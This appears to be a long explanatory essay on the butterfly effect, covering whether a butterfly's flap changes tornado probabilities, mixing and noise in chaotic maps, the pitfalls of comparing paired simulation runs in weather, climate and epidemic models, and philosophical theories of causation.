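The letter k stands for the exact state of everything except the butterfly. Park is arguing against the philosopher Barry Loewer, who wrote that a flap off the coast of Africa can change the probability of a storm in the Caribbean. Loewer would be right if "a flap" meant one exact movement of the wings, because that movement and k together determine what happens, so the storm's probability is either 0 or 1. But if "a flap" covers all the ordinary ways of flapping, the probability stays the same.

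An earlier version of Park's paper uses the baker's map, a two-dimensional relative of the doubling map, to show how such a fine pattern forms. Each step flattens a square like dough to twice its width and half its height, then cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. We can color each starting point blue if it will be in the top half after a certain number of steps, and red otherwise.

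For two steps, the colors form four vertical stripes, and anyone who can choose the starting stripe can choose the outcome. For eleven steps, there are 2,048 stripes. If the square is 10 centimeters wide, each stripe is about a twentieth of a millimeter wide, so any region a centimeter wide is between 49.75% and 50.25% blue. Yet moving the starting point sideways by the width of one stripe always changes the outcome.

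Park acknowledges a gap in the argument. Mixing applies to regions with volume, but if everything except the butterfly is exactly fixed, the remaining possibilities form an infinitely thin slice of all the possible states. Such a slice doesn't have to spread. In the baker's map, starting points that differ only in height get closer together at every step. Park replies that the slice can't be of this kind if changing the flap can change the tornado, and supports this with a simulation of Lorenz's three equations, in which a line of starting states that differ in only one variable spreads over all the states the system normally visits. The simulation is good evidence for the model, but it doesn't prove that the same holds for the weather. The gap closes if the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere is also unknown, because the possibilities then have volume and mixing applies to them directly.

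### A flap and a sneeze

An act can also leave a tornado's probability unchanged because it has no effect on the tornado. In Park's example, someone in London sneezes just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The disturbance has no time to grow, so the tornado touches down whether or not the person sneezes, and however they do it. Its probability is 100% either way.

The flap also makes no difference to the tornado's probability, but almost any change to the flap a month earlier would have prevented the tornado. Changing an act can therefore change an event even when the act makes no difference to the event's probability, although people usually assume otherwise. Their assumption holds for the sneeze, and the probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish cases like the sneeze from cases like the flap.

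In 1972 Lorenz was unsure whether a butterfly's influence could spread through calm air, or cross the equator from Brazil to Texas. If it couldn't, a flap in Brazil would leave the chance of a Texas tornado unchanged for the same reason the sneeze does. Comparing tornado counts in years with many butterflies and years with few would not show whether the influence reaches Texas, because the expected count is the same whether it does or not.

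On the island, the stone is like the sneeze and the paddle is like the flap. The distribution difference is zero for the stone and practically zero for the paddle. It is large for the steering device, which makes a landing in the empty bay much more likely. Park's result does not apply to that device because it assumes that nobody has matched the exact details of the flap to the state of the air, and the device chooses each puff according to the weather at the time.

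### Why exact distributions never merge

The doubling map makes the result look tidier than it usually is. It sends both 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.2, so someone who sees 0.2 can't tell which number came before it. Under the reversible laws of classical mechanics, however, the present state of an isolated system fixes its past as well as its future, so two different states never lead to the same later state. If one collection of atmospheres had a flap and another didn't, the two collections will not share an exact state at any later time, so someone who could read the exact state could always work out whether the butterfly had flapped.

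Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska (2024), in *Temporal Entropy Evolution in Stochastic and Delayed Dynamics*, give the general result. They measure how far a probability distribution f is from the system's long-run distribution f* by its conditional entropy:

H(f | f*) = −∫ f(x) ln( f(x) / f*(x) ) dx

This measure is zero if the two distributions are the same and negative if they differ. In a reversible deterministic system it never changes, so by this measure the exact distribution never gets closer to the long-run one.

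The baker's map shows how this can be true of a system that mixes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can write a point's horizontal position and height as a single string of binary digits, with a dot separating the two. Each step of the map moves the dot one place. The digit that leaves the horizontal position becomes the first digit of the height, so the map never erases a digit.

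Suppose an act sets the fifth digit of the horizontal position to 1 instead of 0, and all the other digits are random. In the doubling map, the digit disappears after five steps. In the baker's map, after five steps it determines whether the point is in the top or bottom half of the square. After 25 steps, it is the 21st digit of the height. If we divide the square into about two million horizontal strips, the digit now determines only whether the point is in an odd- or even-numbered strip.

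A coarse description removes this difference. Someone who measures the height to one part in a million will find the same probabilities whichever way the act set the digit. A more precise instrument would only delay this, because the strips halve in thickness at every step. In the ink comparison, every speck of liquid is still either ink or water (if we ignore diffusion), but a teaspoonful contains threads of both in the usual proportion.

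Physicists use the same step to explain why entropy increases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over what justifies it. Critics ask why nature's behavior should depend on how finely people choose to describe it. The objection has much less force here, because "a tornado in Texas" is already a coarse description, and anyone who asks for its probability has chosen to ignore the strips.

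### What noise adds

Background noise removes the difference even for someone with perfect instruments. If small random jolts disturb a system, two different states can lead to the same later state, so nobody can trace that state back to a single past. Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska show that if the noise affects every variable and a long-run distribution exists, the conditional entropy rises to zero, so different starting distributions all approach the same one. They also point out that no system can be perfectly isolated, since something outside always disturbs it.

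Noise would eventually smooth out differences in probability without chaos, but it would take far longer. *Noise Induced Dissipation in Discrete-Time Classical and Quantum Dynamical Systems* (Wołowski, 2004) compares the doubling map with a translation, which moves every number by the same amount at each step, like the hand of a clock. If ε is the typical size of the random jolts, the smoothing takes about 1/ε² steps under a translation and about ln(1/ε)/ln 2 steps under the doubling map.

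| Size of the jolts | Steps under a translation | Steps in the doubling map |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1 million | 10 |
| One millionth | 1 trillion | 20 |
| One billionth | 1 billion billion | 30 |

Under a translation, only the jolts can spread numbers across the whole range. Random jolts partly cancel, so a million of them move a number only about a thousand times as far as one does. Each step of the doubling map halves the width of the pattern that distinguishes one starting distribution from another. After 20 steps the pattern is about a millionth of its original width, and jolts of that size blur it away.

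Fannjiang, Nonnenmacher and Wołowski, in *Dissipation Time and Decay of Correlations*, also calculate what happens if the blurring occurs only at the beginning and the end, which amounts to preparing and measuring the system imprecisely. For the doubling map the formula is the same, give or take a few steps, so it makes little difference to the timing whether the fine detail is lost to noise along the way or to imprecise preparation and measurement.

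### Before mixing has finished

The formula for mixing describes the limit of infinite time, but over short periods acts do change probabilities. A butterfly's flap makes a slight draft near its wings much more likely. In Park's larger example, warm air drifting off the Gulf of Mexico, together with dense cloud, leads to a big temperature difference between the ground and the air above, which makes a tornado more likely.

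Park accepts that a chain of these short steps links the flap to the tornado, and that each state in it makes the next one highly probable. But the further back the chain goes, the more precisely each state has to be specified. A month before the tornado, "warm air over the Gulf" is much too vague to favor a tornado on a particular day. A state specific enough to do so will practically never occur again, so the chain doesn't support any general claim that flaps lead to tornadoes.

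An act can shift the probabilities of some outcomes for longer than others. Lorenz suggested that a week's average temperature or total rainfall may be predictable further ahead than the weather on each day. An act large enough to show up in those weekly figures could therefore still shift their probabilities after its effect on any particular day had become unpredictable.

### Barriers between regimes

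Some systems never mix fully, because their possible states fall into separate regions that no trajectory moves between. An example is a system made of two doubling maps, one for numbers between 0 and 1 and the other for numbers between 2 and 3. Each map thoroughly mixes the numbers in its own range, but a number that starts in one range never reaches the other. Moving the starting number from the lower range to the upper one therefore changes the probabilities permanently.

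Extinction is a one-way barrier. Once the last breeding pair of a species is dead, no later weather will bring the species back, so a storm that kills the pair permanently changes the probabilities of many events. But a butterfly's flap a month before the storm doesn't change those probabilities. The weather scrambles the flap's influence long before the storm arrives, so the storm is just as likely to hit the pair's island with the flap as without it.

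### Steady pushes

A wingbeat changes the state of the atmosphere once, and mixing removes the effect of that change on the probabilities by carrying all starting states toward the same long-run distribution. Greenhouse gases change the long-run distribution itself, which mixing can't undo, because they continually change how much heat escapes to space and so alter the rules by which the state develops.

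The rules for the real atmosphere also change with the seasons, so the relevant distribution changes too. Park argues that a flap still doesn't alter the probabilities, because atmospheres with and without it converge on the same distribution for a given date, such as the one for Texas in May.

A small steady change can have a large effect on how often rare events happen. Suppose a city's average July temperature varies from year to year along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and greenhouse gases raise the mean by 1°C. The share of Julys at least 2°C above the old mean rises from about 2% to about 16%. A butterfly can still affect which years have the hot Julys.

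A steady push differs from a wingbeat in how long it lasts, and it can be extremely weak. If the paddle on the island ran for centuries, it would be a steady push and would change how often storms reach each part of the coast. Chaos amplifies the paddle's effect on where each storm goes, but the shift in long-run probabilities is usually roughly proportional to the strength of the push, so nobody could detect it.

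## What goes wrong when one simulated run is subtracted from another

Researchers can run a weather model twice from the same starting weather, which they can't do with the real atmosphere. To find out how irrigation affects rainfall, they can run the model once with wet fields and once with dry ones, then subtract one run from the other. This gives the exact difference between the two runs, but in a chaotic model most of that difference may be peculiar to that pair. Repeating the experiment from slightly different weather could put the extra rain somewhere else.

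### Noise faster than sound

Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018), in *Seeding Chaos*, found an especially misleading form of this problem in the Weather Research and Forecasting model. Any difference between two runs sent tiny changes through every variable in the model at many times the speed of sound. They think the cause is how the model does its arithmetic. It calculates what happens at each point on its atmospheric grid using values from several nearby points, so a numerical error can spread several grid points at every time step, however slowly real air would carry a disturbance.

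In one experiment in *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, Ancell changed the soil moisture in one area and tracked the temperature near the ground. The table gives the size of the temperature difference between the two runs, in degrees Celsius.

| Minutes after the start | At the source | 500 km away | 1,000 km away | 1,500 km away | 2,000 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
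| 10 | 0.18 | 0.000025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.000047 | 0.00000024 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.000048 | 0.000068 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.000061 | 0.000013 | 0.000055 | 0.000012 |

The noise traveled at 3,800 kilometers per hour, about three times the speed of sound. Distant rainfall began to differ between the runs after two or three hours, but a wind of 100 kilometers per hour would take 20 hours to carry damp air 2,000 kilometers. Ancell therefore concluded that the noise very likely caused the rainfall differences.

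In dry air the noise probably stays too small to matter. Where moist air is rising and forming rain, the noise can grow within a day into differences as large as a region of heavy rainfall or a rotating thunderstorm. A researcher who subtracts the runs then sees a new storm far from the wet fields and can easily think of a physical reason for it.

Smoothing the model's output and adding artificial friction did not stop the noise. In the conference talk *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments*, Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) proposed two statistical methods that they hoped would separate the physical response from the noise. EOF analysis finds the spatial patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strongly the later weather depends on particular earlier conditions.

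Even with perfect arithmetic, the wet fields would disturb the air, and after a few weeks the two runs would have unrelated storms, just as they would after a butterfly's wingbeat. The difference between the runs would correctly describe what irrigation did on that occasion, but a farmer couldn't use it to learn whether irrigation generally brings rain.

*A Simple Ensemble Approach for More Robust Process based Sensitivity Analysis* raises the same doubt about tests that rely on a single pair of runs. It proposes using ensembles instead, which are sets of runs that start from slightly different states. Researchers can run one ensemble with the change and another without it, then compare the two.

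### Thirty versions of one climate

Climate scientists have measured how misleading a single run can be. In *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015) ran one climate model 30 times for the years 1920 to 2100. Every run had the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences. Apart from the first two, the runs differed at the start only by random changes of about 10^-14 degrees in air temperature, roughly the size of the computer's rounding errors.

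The atmosphere no longer reflected its starting state after a few weeks, but the runs were still far apart decades later. The table shows how much winters warmed or cooled in pairs of runs that differed sharply from each other.

| Region and period | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| US East Coast, 1979–2012 | +3°C | −3°C |
| Much of Eurasia, 1979–2012 | +3°C | −2°C |
| Part of Asia, 2013–2046 | +6°C | −3°C |

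Someone who subtracted the second East Coast run from the first would find that a change of a hundred-trillionth of a degree in 1920 had warmed the region's winters by 6 degrees. That is correct as the difference between those two runs, but another change of the same size could just as easily have cooled the winters.

In all 30 runs, which assumed very high emissions, the world warmed by about 5 degrees by 2100, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees. In the average of the runs, the Arctic warmed fastest and land warmed more than the sea. Few single runs resembled this regional pattern.

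Different climate models also disagree about regional warming. Kay and colleagues compared the spread among their runs with the spread among 38 other models. For winter temperature trends over 34 years, the two spreads were statistically indistinguishable in many regions, so chaos alone could account for the disagreement there, without any differences in the models' physics.

This estimate depends on how well one model reproduces natural variability. The runs began with almost the same ocean conditions, and the ocean changes much more slowly than the air, so they probably missed some of the possible variation. In every run, the eastern tropical Pacific cooled less than it really did in recent decades. There is only one real climate history to compare with the runs, so it is hard to tell whether the model was wrong or 30 runs were too few.

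The number of runs needed depends on how large the effect is compared with the spread between runs. If s is the standard deviation of that spread and each ensemble has n independent runs, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is:

standard error = s·√(2/n)

Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of s across runs. To detect an effect one tenth as large as s, with the effect equal to twice its standard error, a researcher needs 800 runs with the change and 800 without it. Detecting an effect one millionth as large as s would require 8 trillion of each. In a single pair of runs, a change with the smaller effect could produce as large a difference as a change with the larger one.

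Researchers sometimes hope to find no effect, as when they make a weather model faster by calculating with fewer digits. Doing so changes every storm, so comparing two individual runs can't show whether the lost precision matters. Saffin and colleagues suggest comparing the probability distributions of two ensembles instead. In tests on an atmospheric model called SPEEDY, about 3.5 decimal places seemed to be enough. There was likewise no reason to think that Lorenz's rounding in 1961 had changed his model's climate, even though it changed the weather.

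### A slope of 10^100

A researcher may also want to know how strongly a result depends on each setting in a model. Changing the settings one at a time takes a separate run for each. The adjoint method needs only one run. It works backward through that run to calculate how much the result would change for an infinitely small change in each setting, but the answers can be absurd if the model is chaotic.

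Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, demonstrated this with Lorenz's three equations from 1963. They varied ρ, which represents how strongly the fluid is heated, and measured the average of the variable z over a run. In runs long enough to go around the system's typical path about a hundred times, raising ρ by 1 raised the average by about 0.96, whatever the starting state. The adjoint method, applied to runs of the same length, gave slopes of the order of 10^100.

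The method had made no mistake. The slope for a single run grows with the length of the run, T, roughly as

slope ≈ e^(λT)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For ρ near Lorenz's value of 28, the measured growth rate was 0.93, which gives about 10^53 for a run of 131 time units. Higher values of ρ gave faster growth, and the largest slopes.

A graph of the average of z against ρ slopes gently upward but is covered in tiny spikes, because a very small change in ρ puts the run on a different trajectory and moves the average slightly up or down. Longer runs make the spikes shorter, because chance variations average out, but the spikes narrow much faster than they shorten, so their sides get steeper. In one case, Lea and colleagues increased ρ from 57 to 57.175 and the average over a fairly short run fell, despite the upward trend. The adjoint method measures the slope of a spike's side. The effect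 of an infinitely small change never saturates, so nothing limits how steep that slope can get.

Very short runs avoid the spikes but may end before the real effect has developed. Lea and colleagues cite an earlier adjoint study of a ten-day run, which found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the air near the ground by 0.12 degrees. Models in which the ocean could respond gave 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. The ten-day study held the sea's temperature fixed, and ten days would have been far too short for the sea to warm anyway.

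For Lorenz's equations, an intermediate run length works. Lea and colleagues cut their long run into 299 pieces, calculated the slope for each and averaged them. The result was usually within about 10% of the right answer and took the same amount of computing as the calculation that had given 10^100. They doubted that this would work reliably in a full climate model, where different processes develop at very different speeds. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* reports a similar pattern for wind-driven ocean currents. With weak winds the model was not chaotic and the adjoint method converged on a stable answer, but with stronger winds only the direct comparison did.

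### One extra random number

Epidemic simulations can go wrong in a similar way even when the disease itself isn't chaotic. Many are agent-based models, which follow individual people and use random numbers to decide who catches the disease, how long symptoms take to appear and so on. A starting value called a seed determines the list of random numbers the computer uses. Giving two runs the same seed gives them the same list, but it doesn't guarantee that the same events get the same numbers in both runs.

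Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why it often fails. Their example has two people who cannot infect each other, and the intervention is to vaccinate person 1. To add some numbers of our own, suppose the list begins 0.3, 0.1, 0.8, and a person is infected if their number is below their risk. Person 1's risk is 0.4 without the vaccine and 0.2 with it, and person 2's risk is always 0.5.

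| | First number: 0.3 | Second number: 0.1 | Third number: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No vaccine** | Person 1 catches the disease | Sets how long person 1's symptoms take to appear | Person 2 stays healthy |
| **Vaccine** | Person 1 stays healthy | Person 2 catches the disease | Not used |

In the simulation, vaccinating person 1 appears to infect person 2 because the program no longer draws a random number for person 1's symptoms, so every later event receives a different number from the list. Even a placebo vaccine can change the whole simulated epidemic if the program uses one random number to check whether the vaccine worked.

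The remedy is to attach each random number to an event instead of a place in the list. The program calculates each number from the seed and a label such as "infection, person 2". Person 2 then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happens to person 1. A placebo is a good test, because if it changes anything, the numbers are not properly matched.

Matching doesn't change the average result, but it makes the difference between two runs less variable. If Y₁ is the outcome with the intervention and Y₀ the outcome without it, then

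Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2·Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together. Matched runs share random variation, which cancels when we subtract one outcome from the other. If the runs have become unrelated, the covariance is zero, and the difference between their outcomes varies more than either outcome alone.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured how much matching the random numbers helps. They simulated a population of 100,000 in which 10% of mothers received a treatment that prevents severe bleeding after childbirth. The benefit was hard to see with unmatched numbers. With matched numbers, the treatment reduced deaths among mothers in every pair of runs, and the same precision required only a thirty-eighth as many runs.

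Another simulation modeled a program of male circumcision, which reduces men's risk of catching HIV. With unmatched random numbers, continuing the program appeared to cause infections in many pairs of runs. Matching removed most of these results but not all, because in a few runs the program did set off a chain of events that caused more infections. The advantage of matching also shrank over time, as the program's indirect effects reached most of the simulated population. For estimating infections prevented, matching reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 24 after five years, 2.3 after twenty years and 1.4 after fifty.

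So matching removes the differences caused by the program's bookkeeping and leaves those caused by the simulated disease. It can't fix a comparison between two weather runs that have diverged through chaos, because the model's physics causes the divergence.

Matching can still correctly identify an act that does nothing, like the stone on the island. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) uses matching to calculate how much one member of a simulated firefighting team contributed. In 76 of the 256 cases, deleting the member's action left the team's combined firefighting unchanged. With shared random numbers, the two fires are then identical, so the member gets no credit. With independent random numbers, the two fires differ by chance, so the member can get credit or blame for an action that changed nothing.

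The modeller still has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a clinic appointment at which a patient sees one infectious worker in the first run and a different, equally infectious worker in the second. If the random number for infection is assigned to the appointment, the patient gets the same draw in both runs, but if it is assigned to the pair of people, the draw changes with the worker. Both choices are coherent, but they suit different questions. Some events have no match at all, such as the illnesses of a child whose mother survives in only one of the runs.

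### Working out a run that never happened

Outside a simulation, nobody has a list of the random disturbances a system received. To work out what would have happened, a researcher has to infer those disturbances and the system's state from imperfect measurements, then run a model forward with one thing changed.

In *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactual predictions on Lorenz's equations and another chaotic system. They generated noisy measurements, used an algorithm to estimate the states, disturbances and settings from them, and then changed one starting value by 0.0001. The algorithm reconstructed the original trajectory well even when its predictions of the altered one were badly wrong.

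Aalaila and colleagues made their test harsher than necessary by comparing the predictions with an altered trajectory that had no random disturbances, although the original did. In a chaotic system, those disturbances would separate the predictions from the altered trajectory even if the algorithm had estimated everything perfectly. The result is still credible, since small errors in the settings would also grow.

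### Large effects and consistent effects

In the blog post *More on the piranha problem, the butterfly effect, unintended consequences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman criticizes a style of psychology research by contrasting two claims that sound alike. The first, the butterfly effect, is that a trivial act can have a large effect that nobody can predict. The second, made in some psychology papers, is that a trivial act, such as showing people words associated with old age, has a large effect that is also consistent and predictable. Evidence that small things can matter a lot supports only the first claim.

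Gelman doubts that behavior can have many large, predictable influences, an idea he calls the piranha principle. If dozens of minor experiences each strongly influenced behavior, they would interfere with one another, and a consistent effect of any one would be hard to see. A reader objected that car crashes, cyanide and gunshots all have large, predictable effects on whether people die. Gelman replied that these are rare and act immediately, so, like piranhas in separate tanks, they seldom interfere with one another the way common, everyday influences do.

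The post doesn't prove the principle, but a simple version is easy to calculate. Suppose that several independent influences add together, and each is present in half of all people. An influence that shifts the outcome by a full standard deviation accounts for a quarter of its variance, so at most four influences can be that strong.

Many causes can each have the largest possible butterfly effect on the same outcome. Suppose a hundred switches control a lamp, which is on when an even number of them are up and off otherwise. Flipping any one switch changes whether the lamp is on, so all hundred have the largest possible effect. But if the other ninety-nine are set at random, the lamp is on half the time whichever way the remaining one points.

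## Whether the butterfly causes the tornado

If flipping one of the hundred switches turns the lamp off, most people would say that the flip caused it. Far fewer would say that a butterfly caused a tornado, although the two cases are alike. In both, the outcome depends on the act, but the act doesn't make the outcome more likely.

Most causes have both features. When a thrown rock breaks a bottle, the throw made the bottle more likely to break, and the bottle would not have broken without it. Philosophers have built theories of causation on each feature, and Park compares the theories' answers for the butterfly, which has only one of them.

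### Lewis's two theories

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. Lewis works out what would have happened by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The tornado depends on the flap if it doesn't happen in any of the worlds that lack the flap but are otherwise most like ours.

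On a strict reading of this theory, the flap is not a cause, because a few of those worlds contain the tornado anyway. But the same reading would rule out almost every cause. Park gives the example of an ice cube left on a counter. A tiny share of the possible arrangements of molecules would make the ice cube colder, so on the strict reading it would be false even to say that it would melt.

One repair requires only that, without the flap, the tornado would very probably not have happened. The flap is then a cause of the tornado and of nearly every other unlikely weather event that day. Another repair follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in assuming that a single possible world without the flap is closest to ours. That world is very unlikely to contain the tornado, so the flap is very probably a cause.

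This result may sound absurd, but it follows from the assumption that an event is a cause of any separate event that depends on it in this way. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* treats this assumption as central to all counterfactual theories. The well-known failures of the 1973 theory are cases of causation without dependence. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it, the first throw is the cause, even though the second rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

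Lewis's 2000 theory of causation replaces dependence with influence. One event influences another if small changes in how, when or whether the first happens would change how, when or whether the second happens. Lewis compares this to wiggling one part of a complicated machine to see which other parts move. In the atmosphere, a small change anywhere changes the weather everywhere a month later. Under this theory, nearly every early weather event is therefore a cause of nearly every late one, although the resulting changes follow no pattern.

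### Raising the probability

Other theories require a cause to make its effect more likely. The usual condition for A to cause B is

P(B | A, K) > P(B | not A, K)

where K stands for the background conditions. The flap fails this test whether K describes the rest of the atmosphere exactly or only roughly.

A defender could describe the flap more precisely. The exact movement of the wings, together with the exact state of everything else, makes the tornado certain, while the chance of a tornado without a flap stays very low. Park objects that this compares an exact description of what happened with a rough description of the alternative, which gives strange results in other cases. Suppose someone rides a motorcycle to work instead of taking the safer bus, and arrives unharmed. Given every detail of the ride, a safe arrival was certain, so choosing the motorcycle would count as making it more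 likely than taking the bus would have.

Probability-raising theories also treat the flap and the London sneeze alike, counting neither as a cause. That seems right for the sneeze, but it leaves out the tornado's dependence on the flap.

### Control and sensitivity

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory starts from the idea that causal relationships are the ones people could in principle use to change things. A rooster's crow regularly comes before sunrise, but the relationship isn't causal, because nobody can delay the sunrise by silencing the rooster.

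By this standard the butterfly is a poor cause. Choosing whether it flaps does not help control whether a tornado forms. Choosing the right wing movement would require knowing the exact state of the atmosphere, and the same movement would be useless on any other day. Woodward and two colleagues have suggested that some systems, at some levels of description, may have no straightforward causal interpretation.

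Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) develops a distinction from Lewis that explains what is odd about such cases without denying that they involve causation. A causal claim is *insensitive* if the cause would still have led to the effect under somewhat different circumstances, and *sensitive* if it would not.

In Lewis's example of sensitive causation, a strong letter of recommendation gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have had that job takes another one, displacing someone else, and so on. These people meet different partners and have different children, who eventually die. None of those deaths would have happened without the letter, but Woodward reports that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused the deaths. A point-blank shot through the heart is an insensitive cause, because it would kill its victim in almost any ordinary circumstances.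 Lewis suggested that killing a person, as opposed to causing a death, requires this insensitive kind of causation.

Woodward argues that people care more about whether the effect would still follow from the cause in other circumstances than about whether it would still be missing without the cause. The butterfly reliably meets only the second condition, the one people care less about. In slightly different weather, the tornado would almost always be missing without the flap, but the flap would rarely lead to the tornado.

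The effect's sensitivity to surrounding conditions matters more than the length of the causal chain, since even a long row of dominoes can knock over the last one very reliably. On the island, the paddle's effect on the storm is sensitive to the weather, while the steering device brings storms to the same bay in many kinds of weather. But an effect can be reliable without a goal behind it, as when a boulder rolling downhill crushes a bottle in its path.

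### Dials and triggers

A cause can be reliable and still offer very little choice about what happens. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but only the dial selects a station. Philosophers call the dial a more *specific* cause.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use information theory to put a number on this. The measure is the mutual information between the effect and the settings of the cause when someone sets the cause from outside:

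I = Σ p(c) · p(e | do(c)) · log₂[ p(e | do(c)) / p(e) ]

The sum covers every setting c and every effect e. Here do(c) means that someone puts the cause in setting c rather than finding it there, and p(e) is the overall probability of effect e. The result is the average number of bits a person learns about the setting by seeing only the effect.

A dial that selects each of 16 stations equally often scores 4 bits, because log₂ 16 = 4. A switch that is on half the time scores 1 bit. A switch that is on 99% of the time scores only 0.08 bits, because an observer who sees that the radio is on learns almost nothing new. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only after someone chooses how often the cause takes each setting.

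To apply the measure to the storm, suppose that the storm is equally likely to hit any of 16 stretches of coast and that the butterfly acts weeks beforehand.

| What someone sets | Rest of the atmosphere | Specificity for the landing place |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the butterfly flaps | Exactly fixed | About 0 bits |
| The exact wing movement, chosen from an enormous number | Exactly fixed | About 4 bits |
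| The exact wing movement, chosen from an enormous number | Different each time | About 0 bits |
| The steering device's target, chosen from the 16 stretches | Different each time | 4 bits |

If the rest of the atmosphere is held fixed, the butterfly's exact movements determine where the tornado touches down as specifically as a radio dial determines the station. But the dial can be labeled with station names, whereas a chart matching wing movements to touchdown points would be wrong as soon as the weather changed. The measure therefore distinguishes the butterfly from the steering device only if it covers many different states of the atmosphere.

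Biologists draw a similar contrast. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, considers cases where one protein's presence triggers the growth of an entire body part. The result is enormously complex, but the protein can score at most 1 bit because it acts as a switch with two settings. Adding the protein still dependably starts the growth, whereas a butterfly's flapping doesn't dependably start a tornado.

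### Holding everything else fixed

*Does butterfly affect?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is no reasonable sense in which a butterfly causes a hurricane. Because random disturbances constantly affect real weather, the post argues for comparing the whole range of possible worlds with the flap to the whole range without it, rather than removing the butterfly and keeping everything else the same. In that comparison, the flap's effect would not stand out from the noise.

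A commenter replied that the answer is plainly yes, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory handles counterfactuals by changing one thing and holding everything else fixed, and in a chaotic system the hurricane's path would then be different. The post's comparison answers what Pearl calls an interventional question, about what generally happens when someone makes a butterfly flap, while the counterfactual question is about what would have happened on this occasion. In the terms used for the paired runs, the first question concerns the distribution difference and the second concerns the paired difference.

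The commenter is right about the counterfactual question, and Park gives another reason to hold everything else exactly fixed. A butterfly's flap on Earth cannot affect a tornado on a planet that is too far away. But if we fix only the rough state of that planet's weather, a tornado there is improbable, so we would wrongly conclude that it probably would not have happened without the flap.

The post also compares the butterfly to a speck of dust that makes a pot of supercooled water freeze. Without that speck, another would soon have done the same. The post suggests that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was similar, because international tension was so high that something else would have started the First World War. The comparison does not suit the butterfly, because a particular tornado very probably would not have happened without it.

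Park thinks that the question of whether the butterfly causes the tornado has no correct answer. In ordinary life, people learn about causes by noticing that two things go together and then checking whether changing one changes the other. The dependence they find this way is almost always predictable, so they never had to decide whether "cause" means dependence alone or predictable dependence. Park compares this to entangled particles in quantum physics, where the philosopher Brian Skyrms found that several ideas usually combined in the word "cause" no longer coincide.

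Park's view explains why the theories disagree, and why physicists who understand chaos still describe the flap as a cause. But Woodward's distinction suggests another explanation. The claim that the flap causes the tornado could be literally true and still sound wrong, because people expect causes to be less sensitive. Woodward doesn't take a position on whether such claims are literally true. Either way, the disagreement is about the word "cause", and both sides can accept the same facts about which events depend on the flap and how probable those events are.

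### Causing almost everything

Schwitzgebel and Barandes (2024), in a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World*, use "cause" broadly and argue that almost everything a person does causes almost every type of event. They rely on four assumptions, which they consider plausible but uncertain:

- The universe is infinite in space and will last forever.
- After the stars burn out and matter settles into a thin, nearly uniform state, rare random fluctuations will still produce new galaxies, and will not keep getting rarer.
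- Given endless opportunities, anything with a fixed chance of happening, however small, will almost certainly happen.
- The disturbance from an act never completely dies out.

Raising a hand deflects particles, and some escape into space. One of them eventually hits a dust grain or a star, which then emits or deflects another particle differently. Some of these chains of collisions may end, but each collision can start several new ones. In some distant galaxy, a particle from one chain strikes a radio telescope and sets off an alert. A scientist stops to look at it and doesn't send an email, which postpones a hiking trip on which she would have fallen to her death. Another of these chains leads to a scientist's death in a different galaxy.

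The conclusion covers only types of event smaller than a galaxy, and it excludes unique events, so raising one hand will not make a baseball in the other pass through a wall. A person also cannot reliably control the effects of raising a hand. Schwitzgebel and Barandes point out that raising it slightly differently might send the disturbance to other regions and affect different people. If the argument works, keeping the hand down also leads to countless rescues and deaths.

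The second and fourth assumptions are the hardest to check. A reader of an earlier version, Schwitzgebel's *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021), suggested that the expansion of the universe could eventually leave every particle with nothing to hit. Schwitzgebel replied that mainstream physics, as he understood it, predicts continuing fluctuations. Another reader objected that such a faint signal should no longer be called "causation". Schwitzgebel answered that the scientist would still have died without the photon, and treated the rest as a question of terminology.

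### Good and bad consequences

The question matters more for consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Schwitzgebel's *How Not to Calculate Utilities in an Infinite Universe* (2023) points out that if every act has infinitely many good and bad effects, adding them up appears hopeless, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

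Unpredictable consequences are a problem even if the future is finite. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea what the total consequences of their acts will be, so consequentialism can't guide them. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the problem with someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly delays other people and so changes which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is then a consequence of the help, and these consequences will matter far more than the old lady's safe crossing.

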